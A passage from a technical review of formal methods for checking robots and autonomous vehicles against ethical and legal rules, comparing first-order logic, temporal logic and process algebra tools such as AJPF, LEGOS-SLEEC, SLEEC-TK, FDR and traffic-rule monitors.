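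```
G( B concern(φ1)  ⇒  B others_violate(φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4) )
G( B concern(φ4)  ⇒  B others_violate(φ4) )
```

The last formula means that if the selected plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every plan the agent has not yet tried. The other properties follow the same pattern, but those for more serious concerns have fewer alternatives.

The model checker AJPF confirmed all four. It let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which plans could succeed or fail. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. That is slow for so few states, but AJPF runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out, engineers therefore check the code the robot will use, without slowing the robot in operation.

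The four properties do not prove that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. If the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base, it makes the less ethical choice under the paper's own ordering, because the landing violates two more concerns. But returning to base, the only alternative, also violates φ4, which is on every list, so all four properties still hold. According to the paper, further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

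Someone also has to assign the ranks correctly. In a third scenario, the drone's brakes fail on the runway. The paper's text gives a collision with a manned aircraft the most serious rank, 4, and damage to the drone the least serious, 1, but the published program swaps these numbers. An agent that combined the program's numbers with the paper's ordering would drive straight into the manned aircraft. This is probably an error in the listing, because in the text the agent turns left.

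The paper describes its model checking as preliminary. It uses hard-coded substitutes for a planner, adds beliefs to the program only for verification, and leaves open how the method scales. The proof also depends on the planner listing each plan's risks correctly.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying autonomous systems*, also focus on the choices agents make. This approach separates an agent's decisions from the accuracy of its sensors. For example, AJPF can show that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but the robot may still be somewhere else. For a rule such as R2, an engineer could prove that the agent always decides to call once it believes there is smoke.

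Later work applied the method to robots that predict the consequences of their actions. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a "consequence engine", a component that assesses the robot's options and selects the most ethical one. They used AJPF and exported the model to PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) instead verifies ethical decision models with Petri nets, a graphical formalism for concurrent processes.

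Settling which properties to verify has been harder. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They ask the research community for a more systematic approach.

### How often researchers use each formalism

In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) counted the formalisms in 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. The counts for temporal logic and process algebra differed widely.

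| Formalism | Papers using it for properties | Papers using it to model the system |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 90 | 4 |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | 21 | not listed |
| Process algebra | 5 | 5 |
| Set-based | 15 | 4 |
| State-transition models | not listed | 117 |
| Differential equations | not listed | 12 |

In the survey, model checking appeared in 130 papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Thirty-one papers combined different formal approaches. The survey does not list first-order logic separately, so it does not show how common that logic is.

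These numbers matter in practice because a widely used formalism tends to have better-maintained tools, more worked examples and more engineers who know it. A team that can write its rules in LTL and its design as a state machine has several mature model checkers to choose from, while a team that uses tock-CSP depends largely on FDR.

The numbers are much weaker evidence about which formalism suits normative rules, because the survey covers robots in general, including many papers about navigation and control. The choice of formalism is also often tied to the choice of tool. Of the 65 papers that combined state-transition models with temporal logic, 58 used model checking. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that temporal properties may be easier to explain to stakeholders, but they did not test this.

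The search may have missed relevant work too. Azaiez and colleagues searched for "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving", and warn that this may have favoured these methods. They did not search Springer Link, although Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal-methods conferences. Categories can also overlap. For example, an engineer draws a RoboChart design as a state machine, but the tool checks it as a tock-CSP process.

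### Readiness to act: what refinement can express

The most useful comparison of temporal logic and refinement is Lowe's (2008) *Specification of communicating processes*, which examines which temporal properties a refinement checker such as FDR can test. Lowe starts with two vending machines. After the customer inserts a coin, one machine offers a choice of tea or coffee, while the other selects one of the two internally and offers only that.

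The same difference matters for a care robot that asks a person on the floor whether to call for help:

```
Robot1 = HumanOnFloor → ( yes → Robot1  □  no → Robot1 )
Robot2 = HumanOnFloor → ( yes → Robot2  ⊓  no → Robot2 )
```

Robot1 uses □, which leaves the choice to the user. Robot2 uses ⊓, which means that the robot chooses internally, so it sometimes accepts only "yes" and ignores a refusal. Either answer can follow a fall in both robots, so they have the same traces. No property of traces can therefore distinguish them, although only Robot1 respects the user's autonomy.

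CSP can distinguish Robot1 from Robot2 by their failures. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the process can refuse afterwards. After `HumanOnFloor`, Robot2 can refuse `no`, but Robot1 cannot. SLEEC-TK defines compliance by comparing traces, so it would not distinguish the two robots.

Lowe added the missing idea to temporal logic as a new basic statement, `available a`, which means that the process would perform event a if its environment attempted it. The robot's duty to listen then becomes:

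```
G( HumanOnFloor ⇒ X( available yes ∧ available no ) )
```

Lowe was surprised to find that ordinary failures are not enough to check such formulas. Consider the requirement that a stop button works either now or after the next event, `available stop ∨ X available stop`. A failure records refusals only at the end of its trace. If the trace is empty, the button might still work after the next event, and if the trace contains an event, the button might have worked before it. So no single failure can show that the requirement is violated, and even a robot whose button never works would pass. Refusal traces solve this by recording what the process refuses before each event. Lowe notes that FDR had recently gained support for them.

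Refinement, in turn, cannot check that a robot eventually calls for help. As the curtain rule without a deadline showed, a rule process that waits for an event also accepts a robot that waits forever. Lowe proves that no other specification process can rule out the endless wait. To accept every robot that eventually calls for help, the process must accept waits of every finite length, and FDR compares only finite behaviours.

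| Requirement | LTL model checking | Simple refinement check |
|---|---|---|
| an event never happens | yes | yes |
| an event happens within n steps | yes | yes |
| an event eventually happens | yes | no |
| one condition holds until another does, which must happen | yes | no |
| an event happens in every second state | no | yes |
| an event is available | only with an additional basic statement | yes, with refusal information |

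Lowe shows how to translate the formulas that refinement can handle. These formulas may use "always", "next", "and", "or" and restricted forms of negation, but not "eventually" or "until". His program turns a formula into an automaton, much as an LTL model checker does, and then writes the automaton as a CSP process.

He did not consider the missing operators a major loss, because he had never met a case where an unbounded "eventually" was appropriate. FDR can check that something happens within n steps, for n up to a few thousand. This bounded check suits R2 but not the drone's battery rule, which has no deadline.

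These limits apply to simple checks, which compare the robot alone against a specification that does not depend on it. Murray explains that an FDR assertion can also be about a larger process that contains the system, which allows more complicated tests.

Refinement also has an advantage when engineers develop a robot in stages. If a new speech component refines the old one, they can swap it in and every refinement result about the whole robot still holds. With LTL, they would usually have to check each property again or prove that the replacement preserves it.

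### What first-order logic needs before it can check a robot

N-Check works on rules alone, so its formulas contain nothing about what a particular robot can do. To check compliance, an engineer has to write the robot's transitions as formulas too. For the toy robot, let m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on be its states at successive minutes. The formula `Step(m,n)` lists the permitted steps:

```
Step(m,n)  =   ( m = Idle   ∧ (n = Idle ∨ n = Fetch) )
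             ∨ ( m = Fetch  ∧ (n = Fetch ∨ n = Idle ∨ n = Alarm) )
             ∨ ( m = Alarm  ∧ n = Finish )
             ∨ ( m = Finish ∧ (n = Finish ∨ n = Call) )
             ∨ ( m = Call   ∧ n = Idle )
```

Bounded model checking joins a fixed number of steps and adds the breach the engineer is looking for. The robot breaks R2 if an alarm sounds and there is still no call two minutes later. Since the toy robot needs two steps to reach Alarm, the earliest breach is:

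```
m₀ = Idle ∧ Step(m₀,m₁) ∧ Step(m₁,m₂) ∧ Step(m₂,m₃) ∧ Step(m₃,m₄)
          ∧ m₂ = Alarm ∧ m₃ ≠ Call ∧ m₄ ≠ Call
```

A solver returns Idle, Fetch, Alarm, Finish, Finish. With only three steps, it finds no solution because the deadline has not yet passed, so an engineer who stopped there would have missed the fault. A negative result covers only runs up to the chosen length, unless the engineer can show that longer runs add nothing new.

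The states in these formulas can include numbers as well as names, so a solver can handle a battery level or a distance without the finite range that FDR needs.

Theorem proving covers runs of any length. Suppose the engineers repair the robot so that it can spend only one minute in Finish. They can then prove from the new `Step` formula that Finish always follows Alarm and that Call always follows Finish. These facts show that the robot calls exactly two minutes after every alarm, however long it has been running. The proof would still work if the engineers added a thousand other states, provided they left the steps from Alarm and Finish unchanged.

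Most proofs are harder because the rule is too weak to prove step by step. The engineer has to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies the rule. For a robot with a timer, the invariant might be that the timer never exceeds two minutes while a call is due. Tools can suggest invariants, but complicated designs often need an expert.

In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet considers conflicting moral rules and an ethical rule that determines which should take priority. He derives formal properties from these rules and uses a prover to check whether the properties follow from the agent's behaviour. The Liverpool agent also ranks conflicting concerns, but AJPF checks it by exploring its runs.

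Instead of building a full transition model, a team that already uses LEGOS could save work by describing the robot through its requirements, as Feng and colleagues did for the data centre they tested against privacy law. For ALMI, one formula might say that a busy robot never calls within three minutes of a smoke alarm. If the robot can be busy when the alarm sounds, LEGOS would find that this description contradicts R2. The result would apply only to robots that meet those requirements.

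## Checking recorded and live behaviour against the rules

Proofs and model checks need an accurate description of the robot, which may not exist if the robot has a learned controller. Such controllers are usually neural networks, which Manganaris and colleagues note are hard to interpret, cope poorly with situations unlike their training data and can fail on maliciously altered inputs. A monitor is a program that reads events and measured values, from a log or live, and compares them with the rules. It needs no description of the robot and works the same way whatever produced the behaviour.

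A monitor's verdict applies only to the behaviour it has checked. Engineers can check more behaviour by running the robot in simulation and searching for a run that breaks a rule, a method called falsification. A breach found this way is a real fault, at least in the simulated robot, but an unsuccessful search does not rule out a breach in some other run.

### A deadline rule as events arrive

ALMI's rule R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. A monitor for R2 needs to store only the time of the oldest unanswered alarm, because one call answers every alarm so far. Times below are in minutes and seconds.

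| Time | What happens | Verdict on the latest alarm | Verdict on R2 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | smoke alarm | not yet known (call due by 5:00) | not yet known |
| 4:10 | emergency call | satisfied | not yet known |
| 9:00 | smoke alarm | not yet known (call due by 11:00) | not yet known |
| just after 11:00 | no call has come | violated | violated |
| 11:30 | emergency call | violated | violated |

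R2 as a whole never counts as satisfied while the robot is running, because another alarm may always come. By contrast, a single test permanently satisfies a rule such as "the robot must test its alarm at some point", and no finite record can violate it. The version of R2 without a deadline, `G( alarm ⇒ F call )`, is useless for live monitoring because the verdict is always "not yet known".

The monitor also needs a clock. No event occurs at 11:00, so a program that runs only when an event arrives would not report the breach until the next one, possibly hours later. If messages travel over a slow network, the monitor must wait briefly for late ones, or it may report a breach that did not occur.

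The same kind of monitor works for traffic law. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies one to the rule that a car should start within 100 time units once the light is green and the way is clear, and adds a probabilistic model to predict breaches. If the car is still stationary after 95 units, it is quite likely to miss the deadline, but an ordinary monitor still outputs "not yet known".

### Robustness: how close a robot came to breaking a rule

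Signal temporal logic (STL) can also grade behaviour. Suppose a car must always stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, which is `G( distance ≥ 20 )` in STL, and its sensor measures 26, 22 and 18 metres. The margins are:

```
26 − 20 =  6
22 − 20 =  2
18 − 20 = −2
```

The robustness score of an "always" formula is the smallest margin. Here it is −2, so the car broke the rule by 2 metres. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, so `F( distance ≥ 20 )` scores 6. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger and "not" reverses the sign. After the second reading the score was still 2, which gave some warning that the gap was closing. A true-or-false monitor would not have reported a problem until the third reading.

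The score reflects only the worst moment, so 18 metres for a tenth of a second counts the same as 18 metres for an hour. Combining rules means taking the smaller margin, so an engineer must first put margins such as "2 metres to spare" and "1 km/h to spare" on a common scale. Rules about events, such as R2, have no natural margin, but the engineer could create one by measuring the time since the oldest unanswered alarm and requiring it to stay at or below two minutes. A call that came 30 seconds late would then score −0.5 minutes.

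Rewarding extra distance isn't always desirable in a planner that uses robustness, so *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) caps the score at zero. The first two readings above would both score 0 and the third −2. Larger violations therefore score lower, but all lawful behaviour scores the same.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, also grades violations by the importance of the rule. Its error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, so a car that breaks the rule against collisions (weight 2³) and the one on clearance to the right (weight 2⁰) gets 9. If there were only one rule at each lower weight, a collision alone (8) would count for more than breaking all the lower-weighted rules together (4 + 2 + 1). The sum ignores how badly the car broke each rule, which robustness can measure.

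### German motorway rules in MTL

The best-documented set of monitored legal rules concerns German motorways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then defined predicates such as "in the same lane" and combined them into an MTL formula. The paper presents nine rules. The one on safe distance is, with shorter names:

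```
G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in )  ⇒  safe_distance )
```

O means "once" and P means "previously", so both operators refer to the past. The part `cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in` is true only at the moment when the other vehicle starts to cut in. The driver then has three seconds to restore the distance. Since the formula refers only to the present and the past, a monitor can evaluate it immediately.

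Another rule forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from the access ramp. The formula defines "about to join" as "joins later in the recording". This is easy to check afterwards, but a live monitor would have to wait or predict what the other driver will do. Maierhofer and colleagues left live evaluation to future work.

They tested eight of the rules on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic, and the rule about joining vehicles on a separate scenario. They evaluated more than 2,500 trajectories, each several seconds long. The table below shows the share of vehicles that did not comply, calculated from the compliance rates in the paper.

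| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.08% |
| Obey the speed limits | 22.08% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.07% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.83% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 0.21% |
| Do not stop | 0% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 0% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| At least one of these rules | 63.44% |

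The separate rates add up to 65.27%, barely more than the combined rate, so at most 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule.

These figures describe ordinary drivers, because the recordings show normal traffic. The zeros are little evidence of how well anyone drives, because, as the paper acknowledges, the situations in question did not occur in the recordings. For example, a driver who never meets congestion cannot break the rule about leaving an emergency lane. A monitor's report is much more informative if it also counts how often each rule applied.

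The 37% depends on values the researchers chose. Their safe-distance formula assumes that the car behind reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 10 m/s², and that the one ahead can brake at 10.5 m/s². By the author's calculation, a car travelling at 108 km/h then needs a gap of about 11 metres behind another car at the same speed, and about 30 metres behind a lorry at 80 km/h. A reaction time of one second, more realistic for a person, would add 21 metres to both gaps and could only increase the number of violations.

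A different definition of safe driving can give very different results. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translated an industry model of safe driving into STL and found that violations were infrequent in the traffic selected for the study and that monitoring was efficient in heavy traffic. But *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) objects that the model's rules have no legal basis. A car could therefore pass such a monitor and still break the law.

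### Traffic-rule monitors in 2025 and 2026

For *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues installed a live monitor in cars running 20 different driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual vehicles. Seventeen of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at a crossing. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. However, the researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations and counted every system that committed at least one, so the figures don't show how often these cars would break the law in normal traffic.

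Jian and colleagues did not use temporal logic in the monitor because they consider it too laborious for experts to write every rule as a formula and update the formulas whenever the law changes. Instead, they used a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to driving situations and to extract what the driver must and must not do. The matching step found 95% of the situations to which a provision applied, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong. The extracted duties scored 0.73 and the bans 0.77 on a measure of word overlap with requirements that people had derived, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores were much higher than those of the other methods they tried, but a lawyer would still have to review the requirements before anyone relied on the monitor's verdicts.

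Neither method removes the vagueness of the law. Yu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, identify unclear compliance thresholds as a major obstacle to detecting illegal driving. A formula at least shows which threshold its writer chose. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, object that manufacturers typically embed traffic rules in various parts of a car's software, and argue for one explicit, central set that formal methods can enforce.

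Monitoring can also support a proof about a design by detecting when the real system departs from the proof's assumptions. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies both methods to the controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

### Rules about particular people

Suppose a care home requires its robot to call for help within four minutes for each resident who falls. Ana falls at minute 0 and Ben at minute 1, and the robot calls about Ben at minute 2. A monitor that knows only the events `fall` and `call` would accept this, because a call follows both falls in time. First-order temporal logic can name the resident:

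```
G ∀p ( fall(p) ⇒ F[0,4] call(p) )
```

A monitor for this formula looks for every person p who makes `fall(p) ∧ ¬F[0,4] call(p)` true. It keeps a table of open cases, with Ana due by minute 4 and Ben by minute 5. The call for Ben removes him from the table. Once minute 4 has passed, the monitor reports a violation for Ana.

Not every first-order formula works in such a monitor. MonPoly, a well-known tool from David Basin's group at ETH Zurich, imposes two main restrictions:

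- **The future must be bounded.** The monitor can decide `F[0,4] call(p)` after four minutes, but might wait forever for `F call(p)`. Operators about the past need no bound.
- **Every table must be finite.** The condition `¬visited(p)` is true of everyone in the world whom the robot has not visited. Writing `resident(p) ∧ ¬visited(p)` limits the answer to the home's residents.

Monitoring a formula that meets both restrictions can still take a lot of memory. If the robot may share photographs only of people who have consented at some point, the monitor must store the identity of everyone who has ever consented.

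Checking a finished log is simpler. A program can evaluate an FOL* rule by going through the events and looking for a matching call for each fall. Traffic monitors often avoid first-order temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues, for example, calculate the predicates first and then check the MTL formula for the monitored car paired with each other vehicle within sensor range. This works well when the rule concerns two vehicles at a time and the sensors supply the list of vehicles.

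### Rules that choose or block actions

Reporting a missed emergency call doesn't help the person who needed it, so some systems apply the rules before the robot acts. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that adjusts the actions a robot chooses without rewriting its program. The method is meant for agents that adopt new norms while running, for example when they enter a place with its own rules.

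They write norms in a part of LTL that concerns only the current state and the next step. Longer requirements need an extra proposition that carries a duty forward. With one step per minute, R2 could look like this, where `due` is the extra proposition:

```
alarm  ⇒  X( call ∨ due )
due    ⇒  X call
```

At each step, the agent applies the norms in this order:

1. It considers the actions its own program would choose, and takes one that satisfies all the norms.
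2. If there is none, it takes any other action available to it that satisfies them. It can also wait for a step.
3. If that fails too, it stops.

A robot may stop because its norms conflict. In the paper's example, a care robot must leave the room as soon as the family enters, and must hold a device as soon as the doctor asks. If both happen at once, the robot cannot comply and stops. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this weak compliance, because every action the robot took obeyed the norms. Strong compliance requires the robot to obey the norms at every step without stopping in this way. They prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it never reaches a state in which the norms contradict each other or require something it cannot do.

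One result is that any agent can comply strongly if every norm only forbids some action at the next step, because the agent can always wait. This guarantee assumes that waiting is harmless, so it does not apply to a car on a motorway, where stopping outside congestion is itself a violation.

The method looks only one step ahead, so it takes little compute but can lead the robot into avoidable conflicts. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0 and ALMI continues to fetch ingredients, which the norms still allow. At minute 1 the user falls and refuses help, which bans a call at the next step. The call is then both required and forbidden, so the robot stops. A planner that considered later steps could have made the call at minute 1. Checking the rules for situational conflicts beforehand would have revealed this case to the team.

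Calinescu and colleagues propose guardrails that remain separate from the rest of the robot's software. If a care home changes its emergency procedure, engineers can update the guardrail without fully retraining the robot. Blocking actions is enough to enforce a ban, such as the one on calling after a refusal, but it cannot enforce R2, which a robot can break by doing nothing. To enforce R2, the guardrail must be able to place the call itself or make the robot do so.

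### Using a process as a monitor

A tock-CSP rule can serve as a monitor with little extra work. A program feeds each recorded event to the rule process, adds a tock event for each time unit, and reports a breach when the process refuses an event.

The process also lists the events it will accept next, so a guardrail can allow the robot's intended action if it is on the list. If the list contains no tock, time has run out and the robot must act immediately. LTL and MTL formulas contain the same information, but an engineer has to convert them into automata to extract it. A guardrail can restrict only the robot's own actions, because it cannot refuse events such as a smoke alarm or a fall.

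How the published translation handles repeated triggers matters more here than in a design check. A monitor built from the equations for the thirty-minute curtain ban would wrongly report a breach by the robot if the user asked twice, so the team would have to correct the process before building the monitor.

CSP's main advantage over ordinary temporal logic is that it can describe what a robot is ready to accept, but a log shows little of this. If every user agrees to a call for help, a robot that sometimes ignores refusals leaves the same log as one that respects them. The difference appears only when somebody says "no" and the log records both the answer and the robot's failure to respond to it. Testers can try to trigger this failure by repeatedly refusing help, but a robot that ignores refusals only occasionally may still pass.

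## Choosing and combining formalisms in one project

Few projects need all three formalisms. A team can narrow the choice by working out, in order, which questions it has to answer, what its rules must express, what it knows about the robot, and who will read the results. Identifying the questions often eliminates a formalism before anyone has to learn its notation.

### Which questions need an answer

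Each cell below gives the kind of answer a team gets, then the main limit. The outer columns describe LEGOS-SLEEC and SLEEC-TK where those tools cover the task.

| Task | First-order logic | Temporal logic | Process algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find conflicts | trace into the conflict and the clauses behind it; misses some conflicts that depend on later duties | set of clashing requirements, or a dead-end trace; fewer solvers handle deadlines | trace that ends in deadlock; compares only two rules at a time |
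| Find redundant rules | the rules that make another superfluous; valid for one deletion at a time | yes, or a trace that only this rule forbids; fewer solvers handle deadlines | yes or no for each pair; misses redundancy that involves three rules |
| Find gaps and over-restriction | trace that shows the gap, or the clauses that block a purpose; covers only listed concerns and purposes | same kinds of answer; an engineer must write each query | no check in SLEEC-TK |
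| Show that a robot could always obey | no check in LEGOS-SLEEC | a strategy, or the result that none exists; depends on assumptions about the environment | no check in SLEEC-TK |
| Check a design | breach within a set number of steps, or a proof; an engineer must describe the robot in formulas | run that breaks the rule, even an endless one; state explosion | trace that breaks the rule; finite ranges, and no way to enforce a duty without a deadline |
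| Check a failure rate | no probabilities in FOL* | a probability; only as good as the estimates behind it | no probabilities in tock-CSP |
| Check logs or live behaviour | each missed duty and the person concerned; best for finished logs | satisfied, violated or not yet known, or a margin; live checks of duties need deadlines | first event the rule refuses; repeated triggers need a corrected process |

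A team that has rules but no robot should start with FOL*, because it covers the most faults in the rules alone. Temporal logic has the widest coverage overall and is the only choice for realizability and failure rates. Process algebra is most useful if the team also plans to check a design.

### What the rules have to express

First-order logic and first-order temporal logic suit rules about particular residents or rooms. FOL* and MTL suit long deadlines that need precise timing, since tock-CSP has to count every tick. A duty without a deadline needs LTL, and a rule that tolerates one failure in a hundred needs PCTL. CSP can directly express the requirement that a robot be ready to accept either answer from a user, although SLEEC-TK's comparison of traces does not test it.

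All three formalisms can handle a single chain of exceptions, so needing one does little to decide between them. Defeasible deontic logic becomes attractive when exceptions come from several laws with different priorities, but the team can then no longer use the SLEEC tools.

A team can write most of its rules in one formalism and use another for a rule that doesn't fit. For example, it could write 38 rules in SLEEC and the 39th, about the share of alarms the robot answers in time, in PCTL. But no tool would then check the 39th rule for conflicts with the others, so someone would have to do that by hand.

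### What the team knows about the robot

If the engineers have a RoboChart model, tock-CSP is the obvious choice because RoboTool generates the process automatically. If they have another kind of state machine, a temporal-logic model checker will probably need less new work. A design with large numerical ranges may suit a first-order solver or prover if someone on the team can write the robot's transitions as formulas.

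A robot with a learned controller may have no usable model. The team can still check the rules with FOL* and the robot's logs with a temporal-logic monitor, but it can't claim that the robot obeys the rules in situations that the logs don't cover.

### Who will read the results

Lawyers and ethicists need results in the words of their own rules. LEGOS-SLEEC highlights the clauses that cause a fault, which is a strong reason to use FOL* while stakeholders are still writing the rules. Early users had to guess why the tool rejected a file, so its developers added checks for undefined events, wrong data types and misspelt names. FDR's lists of events and tocks suit engineers who know the design.

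Temporal formulas are hard to read, but people don't have to write them directly. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) generates them from structured English, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies it to robot-assisted dressing. Users fill in fields for a requirement's scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response. ALMI's rule R2 would read roughly `upon smokeAlarm the robot shall within 2 minutes satisfy emergencyCall`.

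FRET translates such sentences into LTL, or into a probabilistic temporal logic if the user fills in the probability field. It can also simulate requirements and check whether they are realizable. But it has no field for exceptions, so R3 would need two requirements, one for each answer the user might give. Users can arrange requirements as parents and children, but FRET gives this hierarchy no logical meaning, so a robot that satisfies every child may still break the parent.

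### One rule file, two translations

A team that needs both a sound rule set and a compliant design can keep its rules in one SLEEC file and translate them into FOL* to check the rules themselves and into tock-CSP to check the design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. The tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues at FM 2026, a formal-methods symposium, follows a dressing robot from the first draft of its rules to the verification of its software design. Its presenters included developers of both LEGOS-SLEEC and SLEEC-TK.

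In practice, the combined route has five steps:

1. Stakeholders write the rules, along with the concerns and purposes.
2. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set for vacuous conflicts, then situational conflicts, then gaps and over-restriction, and finally redundancy.
3. The stakeholders repair the rules and repeat the checks.
4. An engineer models the robot in RoboChart, and SLEEC-TK compares the model with each rule.
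5. If the model breaks a rule, the engineer changes the design or the stakeholders change the rule. A changed rule goes back to step 2.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, recommend the order in step 2 because conflicts distort the results of the other checks. Suppose that when a smoke alarm sounds, one rule requires an immediate emergency call, another bans the call for the first ten minutes, and a third requires the robot to unlock the front door. No trace with an alarm obeys both of the first two rules, so the redundancy check reports the third as redundant. If stakeholders deleted it and then resolved the conflict, no rule would require the robot to unlock the door. A conflict can hide gaps in the same way.

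Calinescu and colleagues count cancelling the project as a positive outcome if stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, or if the robot would need a capability that nobody can build or afford.

### When the translations disagree

The main risk of this approach is that the two translations can give a rule different meanings. A duty can then disappear, as happens with the curtain rules.

Rule r6 sets no time limit for the robot's signal after a request. LEGOS-SLEEC treats the missing limit as zero and reports r5, the duty to open the curtains within 30 minutes, as redundant, so the stakeholders delete it. SLEEC-TK treats the missing limit as "at any time", so it passes a design that signals two hours after the request and opens the curtains ten minutes later. Each result is correct under that tool's semantics, but the user waits more than two hours for the curtains to open, which the stakeholders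 wanted within 30 minutes.

Even translations into closely related logics can contain errors. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports a new encoding of SLEEC rules for the solver cvc5. The work exposed "a few soundness bugs" in the existing FOL* encoding and led to several rounds of fixes in both SLEEC and cvc5. A soundness bug can make a tool report a false result.

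A team can look for disagreements between translations by testing them on a small set of shared traces. The stakeholders first decide whether each trace should be acceptable, since two translations can agree and both be wrong. For FOL*, an engineer writes the events, times and measure values as formulas, adds that nothing else happens, and uses the solver to check whether the rule holds. For tock-CSP, the engineer writes a process that performs exactly this trace, with each measure reading immediately after its trigger, and uses FDR to check whether the rule process allows it.

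Every trace should run past the last deadline, because FOL* rejects a trace that ends with a duty still pending, while tock-CSP accepts it. The author derived the verdicts below from the published semantics, assuming one tock per minute and a dressed user.

| Rule | Trace (times in minutes) | FOL* | tock-CSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | alarm at 0, call at 2 | accepts | accepts |
| R2 | alarm at 0, no call by 3 | rejects | rejects |
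| signal after a request, no limit | request at 0, signal at 5 | rejects | accepts |
| open within 30 minutes | opening just before a request in minute 0, no later opening | accepts | rejects |
| no opening for 30 minutes | request at 0, opening at 30 | rejects | accepts |
| no opening for 30 minutes | requests at 0 and 20, opening at 51 | accepts | rejects |
| open within 30 minutes, otherwise call support | request at 0, unrelated support call at 12, opening at 25 | accepts | rejects |

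Exceptions need their own traces. Feng and colleagues list this rule for DAISY, the emergency-department triage robot:

```
when MeetingUser and patientXReligion then not ExaminingPatient
  unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency
```

Two readings of the exceptions give different results on a trace with a medical emergency and no instruction from the user. If the last applicable exception prevails, the robot may examine the patient. If a translation considers the second exception only when the first applies, the ban remains in force during the emergency. The rule also has no time limit, so under LEGOS-SLEEC's convention the ban would last only a single instant.

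Hand-picked traces cover only the differences that somebody thought of. An engineer can instead shorten all the deadlines to a minute or two and generate every small trace. Three events and one true-or-false measure give 16 combinations per minute, so there are 16⁴, or 65,536, traces of four minutes, before counting different orders within a minute.

Some disagreements are easy to remove. Writing out every time limit resolves the one caused by the missing deadline, and using separate event names for different kinds of support call resolves the one in the last row of the table. The disagreement over repeated requests needs a corrected process. Until the team has one, it should not combine the two tools' results for that rule.

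### Language models that propose relations and repairs

The checkers treat names as symbols without meaning. If one rule requires a robot with a low battery to `MuteNotifications` and another requires it to `SendUserWarning` at the same moment, LEGOS-SLEEC will find no conflict. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose relations between such names, for example that two events cannot coincide or that one measure implies another. They prompted it to give a justification before each verdict. A program then removes relations that contradict one another, and stakeholders accept or reject the rest.

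The researchers tried this on the nine rule sets they had already checked with N-Check. GPT-4 proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the stakeholders accepted 53. The accepted relations revealed 13 new faults, all genuine: six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Nine of the 13 were in DAISY's rules. For the self-driving car, only six of 25 proposals were correct, and they revealed no new faults. Reviewing the proposals took between 4 and 30 minutes for each rule set.

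At least one of the paper's examples of a conflict depends on a missing deadline. DAISY must `ExamineState` when it meets a user, but under one relation, meeting and examining cannot coincide. These rules conflict only if the examination is due at the instant of the meeting. Feng and colleagues suggest allowing ten minutes for the examination.

Relations can also supply facts that people forget to write down. For ALMI, `humanAssents imply userResponsive` would rule out the case of an unconscious person who assents. Without that relation, the solver can miss the fault in R3. A wrong relation is dangerous because it removes real situations from every later check. The direction of a relation is easy to get wrong. In the paper's example and prompt, "A happens before B" has its ordinary meaning, but the paper's written definition requires B to come before A.

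*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* presents SLEEC-LLM, a tool for the tock-CSP approach. It gives a language model the rules, their semantics, a description of the robot and FDR's counterexample, and the model generates a plain-language explanation of the conflict and two possible repairs. In a small study, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair four faults, first with the model and then without it on a different rule set.

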